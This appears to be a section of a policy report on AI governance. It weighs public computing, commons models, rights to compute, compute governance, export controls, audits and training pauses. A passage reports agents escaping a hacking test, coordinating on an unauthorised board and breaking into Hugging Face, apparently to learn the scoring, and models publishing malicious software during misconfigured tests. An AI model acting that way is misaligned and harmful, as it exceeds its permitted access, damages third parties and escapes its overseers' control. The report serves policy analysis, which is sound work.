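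| Universal basic compute | Everyone receives an allowance of computing time | $35–53 billion a year for one hour a week per American | Whoever sets the allowance, then each recipient |
| Commons-governed models | Members pool data, machines or work and make the rules together | From a few thousand dollars to many millions | The members |
| Competition and interoperability rules | Customers can switch and rivals can reach them | Enforcement budgets, plus companies' compliance costs | Legislators, regulators and courts |
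| Collective bargaining over data | Associations negotiate what companies may do with members' data | No estimate | Associations and arbitrators |
| "Right to AI" | Communities help to set the aims and limits of AI systems | No estimate | Local councils, assemblies and data trusts |

### Public computing and a universal allowance

In January 2023 a US government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would give academics and others access to computers, data and software through one portal. The task force asked for $2.6 billion, an amount that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent in a little more than a day in the third quarter of 2026. The National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024, with contributions from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft.

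European governments pool their supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and its member states. A 2024 amendment allowed EuroHPC to set up "AI Factories", which offer European users computing capacity for AI training (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*). In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several larger sites, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. One such site might have a quarter of Colossus 2's current computing power.

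Programmes of this size can't match the frontier, but they can still be useful. Marciniak's test is whether universities have enough capacity to check companies' claims and develop alternatives without depending on the firms they are evaluating. A few thousand chips would let a university reproduce many safety experiments or train a fully open, medium-sized model. Switzerland's public universities did the latter in 2025 when they released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens at the national supercomputing centre. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, thirteen times as much as that of Covenant-72B, the best of the models trained over the internet.

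Universal basic compute is a more ambitious and much vaguer idea. Altman suggested on a podcast in 2024 that instead of a universal basic income, everyone might one day receive a share of a future model's computing capacity, which they could use, sell or give away.

Giving each of about 340 million Americans an hour a week on one H100 would require two million chips running continuously, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At $2 to $3 an hour, the programme would cost $35–53 billion a year. The historian's joint fine-tuning project with the other nine archives would take about a month of allowances. But to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, 1.3 million people would have to pool a year of allowances and agree on what to build.

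The scheme could challenge the largest developers only if people pooled their compute, and letting them sell it would make pooling less likely. Most people have no model to train and would reasonably take the money, so the chips could end up back with the companies that wanted them most. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs cheaply to buyers who went on to control the firms. Altman's version would also leave OpenAI in control of how its model answered, though people with a slice of the model could choose what to ask it.

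### Models as a commons

A commons is a resource that a group of users governs for itself. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that shared pastures are doomed, because each herder gains from adding another animal while everyone bears the damage. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later showed that many communities had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without ruining them. She drew eight conditions for success from these cases. For example, members need to know who belongs, each person's use should match their contribution, those affected should be able to change the rules, and penalties should start small.

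Garrido-Merchán applies these conditions to AI. Chip time resembles irrigation water, since one person's use leaves less for others. Weights don't run out when people copy them, but somebody has to document, host and update them, and that work has to be shared.

By this standard most open-weight models aren't commons. Anyone may download GLM-5.3, but only Z.ai decides what goes into the next version. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in 2022, came closer. More than a thousand researchers in an open collaboration called BigScience built it, using about €3 million worth of time on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM was about the size of GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier.

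The ten historians could run the adapter as a small commons. They would agree on who may join, require each member to transcribe some letters, and vote on changes to the adapter. These rules would be hard to enforce. An irrigation group can cut off a cheat's water for a week, but a historian who stops contributing still has a copy of the adapter. She would lose only future versions, so the group would have to keep improving the adapter to give her a reason to contribute.

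Groups that train a model in pieces can keep control of it by never giving anyone the complete weights. Garrido-Merchán warns that pooling computers to train a model and then restricting access to its weights distributes the work but not the power. He concludes that a lasting commons usually has to cover several layers at once, which makes it expensive. Compute is the hardest layer to share, and it is also where most of the concentration is.

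### Rules for companies

Competition law can constrain companies in parts of the AI industry where a right against the state can't. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival and, from 12 January 2027, bans them from charging for the switch. Enforcing such rules costs the public little compared with buying chips, although the companies have to pay for compliance and the cases take years.

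Interoperability is easy for simple uses of a model. Many hosts copy the format in which OpenAI's service accepts requests, so a programmer can often change provider by editing two lines of code. Moving an assistant's memory of a customer, or a set of agents that the customer has tuned to one model's behavior, is much harder. Rules could require companies to export the memory in a common format, but they cannot make another model behave the same way. Marciniak supports competition enforcement but considers it insufficient without public research capacity and proper ways to challenge decisions.

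Cochrane and colleagues also argue that individual rights over data aren't enough, because information about one person usually reveals something about others, as a DNA sample does about relatives. They propose Data Rights Associations, which would negotiate for their members much as trade unions do. Companies would have to bargain in good faith, and a neutral arbitrator would settle deadlocks.

Letting associations negotiate fees for data would give the people who supply it some power over companies that now set the terms alone. But it might entrench those companies. Google could pay fees negotiated by fifty associations far more easily than MiniMax could, and each new agreement would add to a newcomer's costs. An arbitrator could reduce the problem by tying fees to revenue.

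### The "Right to AI"

The "Right to AI" has a different purpose from the rights to compute, encrypt, infer and train. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the term for the power of people affected by AI to shape and govern it, which they see as mainly collective. They take the idea from the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", under which residents, as well as planners and developers, should shape the place where they live. A right to AI would give the historian a vote on how the county uses a model to assess benefit claims, whereas a right to infer would let her run a model of her choice.

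They describe four levels of public influence. At the lowest, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. At the second, companies take some account of users' views, and at the third, governments set binding rules. At the top, citizens control AI through assemblies, data trusts and shared ownership of training data. Experts would still settle technical questions in fields such as aviation.

WeBuildAI, a project to allocate food donations, is the most persuasive of the nine examples. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped design the algorithm that matched donations to recipients. Compared with the human dispatchers, the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas with less access to food when researchers tested it on past data. Participants also said they trusted and understood the process better.

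That success involved a local charity with a fairly clear purpose. Only one of the nine projects directly concerned a leading developer. In that project, Anthropic drew on public views to write principles for a model, and the reported result was that it exposed tensions between ethical frameworks. None of the nine gave the public control over a frontier training budget. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that companies may invite people to take part for show, and that citizens may lack expertise or have parochial biases. They leave to future research the question of who would pay.

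Collective control can also conflict with individual rights. The Ohio voters who blocked data centres were helping to govern AI infrastructure, roughly as Mushkani and colleagues recommend, and HB 392 would let companies challenge the result. After a deepfake scandal, a local assembly might likewise vote to ban running models at home, and the historian would then want a negative right to protect her from her neighbours' decision.

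### When the state owns the computers

Public provision would make some people less dependent on companies and more dependent on governments. Garrido-Merchán notes that officials, not users, decide who qualifies for the American resource and how much time they get. Suppose a university team wanted to use it to test whether the government's own fraud-detection model wrongly accuses disabled people. Without banning the project, a committee could deny it computing time by ranking it just below the cutoff.

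Governments change which research they support. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which runs the American pilot, cancelled hundreds of grants because they no longer fitted its priorities. Many of them were for work on diversity or misinformation. A researcher who depended on the foundation for both salary and computing time could have lost both at once.

It would help if a legislature split the money between agencies and universities, published the criteria, provided an independent appeal, and allocated some of the computing time by lottery among all proposals that meet a basic standard. EuroHPC's structure offers some protection because national centres operate under a common European body, so one government can't control all the machines. Another option is to give researchers vouchers to spend with any provider. Vouchers would prevent officials from controlling access to the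 machines, but much of the money would go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Public computing therefore gives some support to the case for negative rights. A team that lost its public allocation could continue on its own or rented machines if it could find the money and the same government couldn't forbid that too.

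## Whether these rights would weaken AI safety rules

A right like Montana's would probably leave in place audits and reporting duties for the largest AI developers. But it would make it much harder for state and local officials to stop a developer from publishing a model or to order a pause in training. How much this would reduce safety depends on how often officials would need those stronger powers. So far, the evidence that wide access to models is dangerous is limited in biology and stronger in hacking.

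### How compute governance works

Many of the rules that right-to-compute campaigners oppose are forms of compute governance, which means overseeing AI by tracking or limiting access to chips and large-scale computing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can oversee chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which people can copy and send anywhere. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company that such oversight would cover. They point to four properties:

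- Large-scale computing is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that needs a lot of power and cooling, and outsiders can often estimate its size from satellite pictures.
- Chips are excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to hand them over. Nobody can take back an algorithm after its inventor has published it.
- Chips are quantifiable. An official can count them and look up their speed, so a law can set a clear limit.
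- Few companies can supply them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

A government could use these properties to see who can train large models, influence who gets the chips, or enforce rules. The boldest enforcement proposals would build controls into the chip. A chip could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and stop or slow down if the licence expires. Or it could block a very large job until the developer, a regulator and an auditor had each approved it with a cryptographic key, much as locks on nuclear weapons require more than one person. Sastry and colleagues present these ideas as sketches, and disagreed among themselves about which would be desirable.

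They don't think regulating how people use finished models would be enough. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so officials can't find every computer that runs one. Thieves can steal a model even if its developer keeps it secret. A model could also do damage from inside the company that made it before any customer had access, as happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

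### The dangers its supporters acknowledge

Sastry and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword". People do so much on computers that records of their computing can reveal private facts about them. Reports on data centres could leak to competitors or spies. An attacker could take over a remote off switch, and a government that controlled chips could suppress dissent or favour companies that lobbied it effectively. Requiring several parties to approve a training run would stop any one of them from acting recklessly, but would also let each block useful work.

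Their main answer is to regulate only industrial-scale computing. They estimate that in 2022 data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. At early 2024 cloud prices, a training run large enough to reach the American reporting threshold would have cost at least $100 million.

The same limit leaves a gap, because some dangerous models may be small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed every human expert with less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. A harmful model of that size would escape most compute rules. Kembery expects this problem to grow as models get smaller and become easier to hide, to improve after training, and to train on scattered machines. He still thinks compute governance is useful for the largest models, but wants governments to develop other tools for the rest.

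### What governments have adopted since 2024

Governments have mostly chosen reporting duties and export controls. The European, Californian and New York laws described earlier require large developers to disclose information, and Illinois has added outside audits. The United States has also changed its rules several times on who may use American chips abroad.

American export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying certain advanced chips, but those companies could often rent the same chips in a third country. The latest change, which took effect on 19 November 2026, closed this gap by requiring suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre will offer a "significant volume of computing power" to companies from China and certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives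 the cut-off as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cut-off is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could train a model with about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of their top speed, roughly as much as Marin used.

The rule may face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

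### Four measures under the right-to-compute test

Montana's act does not bind the federal government or, in practice, later state legislatures, so the test matters most when a state agency or a city acts under powers it already has. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster on AI than the new Congress, so such cases may become more common.

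If a Montana agency adopted any of these measures as a regulation, a court would have to decide whether the regulation restricts computing and, if so, whether it passes the compelling-interest test.

| Measure | How much it restricts computing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audits of the largest developers | Hardly at all | Survives |
| Identity checks on very large cloud customers | Slightly | Probably survives |
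| Ban on publishing certain weights | Heavily | A broad ban fails, and a narrow one needs strong evidence |
| Order to pause training | Completely, while it lasts | Probably survives for one dangerous run, but not for a whole industry |

### Annual audits

Illinois adopted its audit requirement in July 2026 as part of SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies from 2028 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. An independent auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and examines its internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. To protect trade secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents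 on site and may forbid copying. The developer then publishes the report with sensitive parts removed.

If Montana copied this rule, a developer challenging it would have trouble showing that it restricted anything, because the developer could keep training and selling models during the audit and would not have to stop after a bad report. If a judge applied the test anyway, the agency could cite the risks that the Illinois act addresses, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The judge would almost certainly accept that preventing such incidents is a compelling interest.

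The developer's best argument would be that a milder rule must be possible because California requires no audit. But California relies largely on companies' own reports. The agency could answer that nobody can tell whether those reports are true without checking them, and it would probably win.

Audit requirements easily survive a challenge based on these rights because they interfere so little with them, but this also limits what audits achieve. An auditor can show that a company broke its published safety plan, but not that the plan was good. The maximum fine in Illinois is $3 million, or 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that must be audited.

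### Identity checks for cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer. AGORA's database entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

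A similar state rule would be hard to defend if it covered every account. Someone renting eight chips for a weekend to work through an archive has about 1% of the computing power at which the November rule applies. The agency would have to explain why it needed the renter's telephone number to prevent a catastrophe. The renter might have a good reason to stay anonymous, for instance if the archive named informers.

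The rule would probably pass if it covered only customers who rented at least 760 H100s. At $3 an hour per chip, such a customer would spend about $55,000 a day, and few cloud companies would let a customer spend that much without knowing who it was. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could identify large training customers from information they already have, such as chip hours and how the chips are connected, without looking at the customers' data.

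A determined customer could split the work among ten cloud companies and stay below the limit at each. To catch this, the companies would have to share customer records, which would intrude on many more people. A judge might let each company check its own customers but reject the sharing of records.

### A ban on publishing weights

Montana's definition of computational resources includes tools for the "dissemination" of information, so a developer who uploads weights is using a protected resource. A ban on publishing weights would clearly restrict that use. A ban on every model trained with more than a set amount of compute would almost certainly fail in court, because most of the models it kept from the public would have done far more good than harm.

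A narrower ban might apply only to a model that, in independent tests, had greatly helped untrained people make a pathogen. The government's interest would be compelling, but the developer could propose milder measures, such as leaving the most dangerous biology out of the training data or offering the full model only through a hosted service to laboratories that need it. The agency would have to show that these measures would not work. It could argue that people who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and that nobody can recall the copies.

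The agency would have a much harder case if an equally capable Chinese model were already available. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at certain points in the supply chain. In the November rule, the federal government removed an export control on the weights of very advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

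Two House committee chairmen have suggested limiting where people use a model rather than banning its publication. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A state that adopted this rule for its own computers wouldn't need to pass the test, because the right covers only private use. Such a rule would make it harder to argue that only a ban on publication would be enough.

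### An ordered pause

Suppose an agent in a training run breaks into a hospital's network, and the state orders the developer to stop the run until it fixes the fault. The state would probably win a legal challenge to that order, because the order addresses a specific danger, applies to one company and ends when the fault is fixed.

A six-month ban on all large training runs, like the pause the 2023 open letter asked for, would be very hard to defend. A developer whose systems had caused no trouble would ask why audits, better isolation or an order against the offender weren't enough. The state might answer that every developer uses similar methods and so shares the fault. That could be true, but the state would need evidence about companies whose internal tests it might never have seen.

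The word "demonstrably" would cause the most trouble if the first clear proof of danger were the disaster itself, because a government acting early on experts' warnings would have little proof to offer. The strict test therefore suits familiar risks better than sudden, new ones, which is a good reason not to apply it to the largest training runs.

Congress faces no such test, but it could write one into federal law. A draft bill by Anthropic would let the government halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and only federal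 judges in Washington could order one. This is fairly close to the "strong and specific reason" that Barkley and Chinault want for each restriction, although the proposal comes from a company that would benefit from the protection.

### What experiments and misuse show

The best evidence in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from genetic material. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet.

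The models made no clear difference to how many people completed the whole procedure. Four people (5.2%) completed it with AI and five (6.6%) without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

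This is reassuring but weak evidence. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a large effect. A rough calculation from the completion rates suggests that AI could plausibly have done anything from lowering the rate by nine percentage points to raising it by six, and a six-point rise would nearly double it. The models tested are more than a year old, and no similar trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who might know better what to ask.

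A government that wanted to ban the release of model weights on this evidence would have difficulty meeting Montana's test. But the result doesn't prove that release is safe, because the study could have missed a danger.

Cyber skills are easier to measure because tests can run entirely on computers. If the lag of four to seven months that the UK's AISI estimated in July 2026 also applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the public could download a model with similar hacking skills between January and April 2027. OpenAI's limits on Astra's full cyber capabilities may therefore give defenders only a few months to prepare.

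Misuse of hosted models is better documented than misuse of downloaded ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations. The company estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and said a small number of the attacks succeeded. Keeping the weights secret did not prevent this. But Anthropic could see the attack, close the accounts and warn the targets, which no AI company could have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers. The scarcity of reports about downloaded models is therefore poor evidence that criminals don't use them.

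### Agents that broke into other people's computers

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts the main public library of open-weight models. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and should have been isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. Like the other most alarming incidents of 2026, the attack did not involve criminals or downloaded models.

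METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computers.

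These incidents support rules on the largest developers. The agents did the damage during testing, so a law that covered only released products or dishonest customers would have missed it. An outsider discovered the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, which suggests that companies can't always be relied on to monitor themselves. Audits of how a laboratory isolates its agents might have helped, and would have placed no burden on the historian.

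Supporters of the rights can cite the same facts. Closed weights and professional security teams did not keep these systems under control. A policy that restricted AI to a few laboratories would make everyone more dependent on those laboratories' competence. A mistake by one laboratory running a thousand agents may do more harm than anything a hobbyist could do with one graphics card.

But the incidents also weaken the case for unrestricted release. When open-weight models reach the same level, thousands of people will be able to run agents that may behave the same way, often without a security team or any records that METR could examine. A user could cause an intrusion through carelessness. And a right that companies can claim would help the developers responsible for these incidents resist an order to stop.

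Existing and proposed laws might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face well either. Latham & Watkins say the Illinois act requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but this one caused neither. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether its agents' behaviour met that description. Anthropic's proposed standard for a halt would probably have been even harder to meet, since the government would have to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The House "kill switch" bill that Baeza Garcia describes, which members introduced within days of OpenAI's announcement, seems to set a lower standard.

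### Punishing the act instead of the tool

Barkley and Chinault want states to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They point out that a thief who uses an online platform is still a thief, and that four federal agencies confirmed under President Biden that existing laws apply to automated systems. Regulating conduct is the better approach for most harms, because a law against fraud covers a false invoice whether a person or a model wrote it, without restricting honest users.

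Legal liability works less well when the damage is greater than those responsible could repay. Suppose a start-up with $20 million carelessly releases an agent that causes $2 billion of damage. Victims could recover at most 1% of their losses from the company, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Sastry and colleagues would reserve advance controls on compute for risks of this kind.

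A duty of care falls between punishing harm and requiring permission. It obliges a company to take reasonable precautions but lets the company decide how. The Senate draft that Stan describes includes such a duty. Many developers could accept this duty more easily than a licence requirement. But courts decide what was reasonable, usually after something has gone wrong.

It is also unclear whom to punish when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. Criminal laws against hacking generally require that a person meant to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant to attack Hugging Face. A legislature that relied only on conduct rules would need to make developers responsible for what their agents do, even when nobody intended it.

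### Whether defenders need the models too

Suppose a small hospital depends on appointment software with a hidden flaw, and an attacker needs a capable AI model to find it. If the hospital or its supplier can use an equally good model first, they may find and fix the flaw. A ban on the model would apply to both the hospital and the attacker, but the attacker could still steal a copy or wait for a foreign equivalent. Sastry and colleagues raise a similar worry that rules restricting access to information will mainly hold back law-abiding people.

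Open weights let defenders search their own code for flaws without sending it to an AI company, and adapt the model to unusual equipment. But the hospital can't repair software it doesn't own. If its supplier takes three months to issue a fix, releasing the model to defenders and attackers on the same day favours the attackers. The hospital would do better if defenders had access several months before the public. This is an argument for first letting many more defenders into programmes like OpenAI's, and releasing the weights openly only later.

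The argument is weaker in biology. A software company can sometimes distribute a fix within hours, but developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine takes months even when everything goes well. A model that helped both vaccine researchers and people who wanted to spread a disease could do serious harm before a vaccine was ready. It therefore makes sense to be stricter about models with dangerous biological skills than about models that find software bugs.

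### Rules that leave small users alone

A state could strictly protect ordinary computing while making restrictions on the largest training runs easier to justify. For example, a right-to-compute act could require a compelling interest for any restriction on a home computer, a rented server or a fine-tuning project, but only an important interest and a proportionate rule for restrictions on training above 10^26 operations. The historian would keep all her protection, and the state could order a pause at a major laboratory without having to prove that no milder measure would work.

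Campaigners would worry that officials might lower the threshold later. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year, because one that is sensible today may soon be too strict or too loose. The law could let an agency raise the threshold on its own but require a legislative vote to lower it. Small models with dangerous biological capabilities would still fall outside the rule, so the legislature would also need measures aimed directly at the harm, such as screening of synthetic DNA orders.

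Regulators could also check large training runs without reading a company's data. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a model from Google DeepMind:

1. Each data-centre chip occasionally saves a short fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run that produced those weights.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
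4. The developer shows that its record, when rerun, produces weights with the same fingerprints.

The inspectors don't need to see the training data if the rerun takes place on a machine that both sides trust, and they don't need to examine many chips. If a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing all the secret ones. The checks would show how the company used its chips, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous. They would also require changes to the chips or their software, and a government would have to resist extending the checks to home computers.

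One option is the Manhattan Institute's proposal to give laboratories an antitrust exemption in exchange for releasing open-weight models on a schedule. The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow. If evaluators found a serious danger, the laboratory could delay that release while defenders prepared. In most cases the public would still get a model on a predictable date, which no right against the state could guarantee.

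An emergency power to pause training could let officials stop a single run for fourteen days on reasonable suspicion of danger. A judge would have to see stronger evidence before extending the order. The developer could challenge it at any time and claim compensation if the officials had acted in bad faith. A two-week pause would be expensive but tolerable, since OpenAI chose to suspend some training of its latest models for that long in August 2026.
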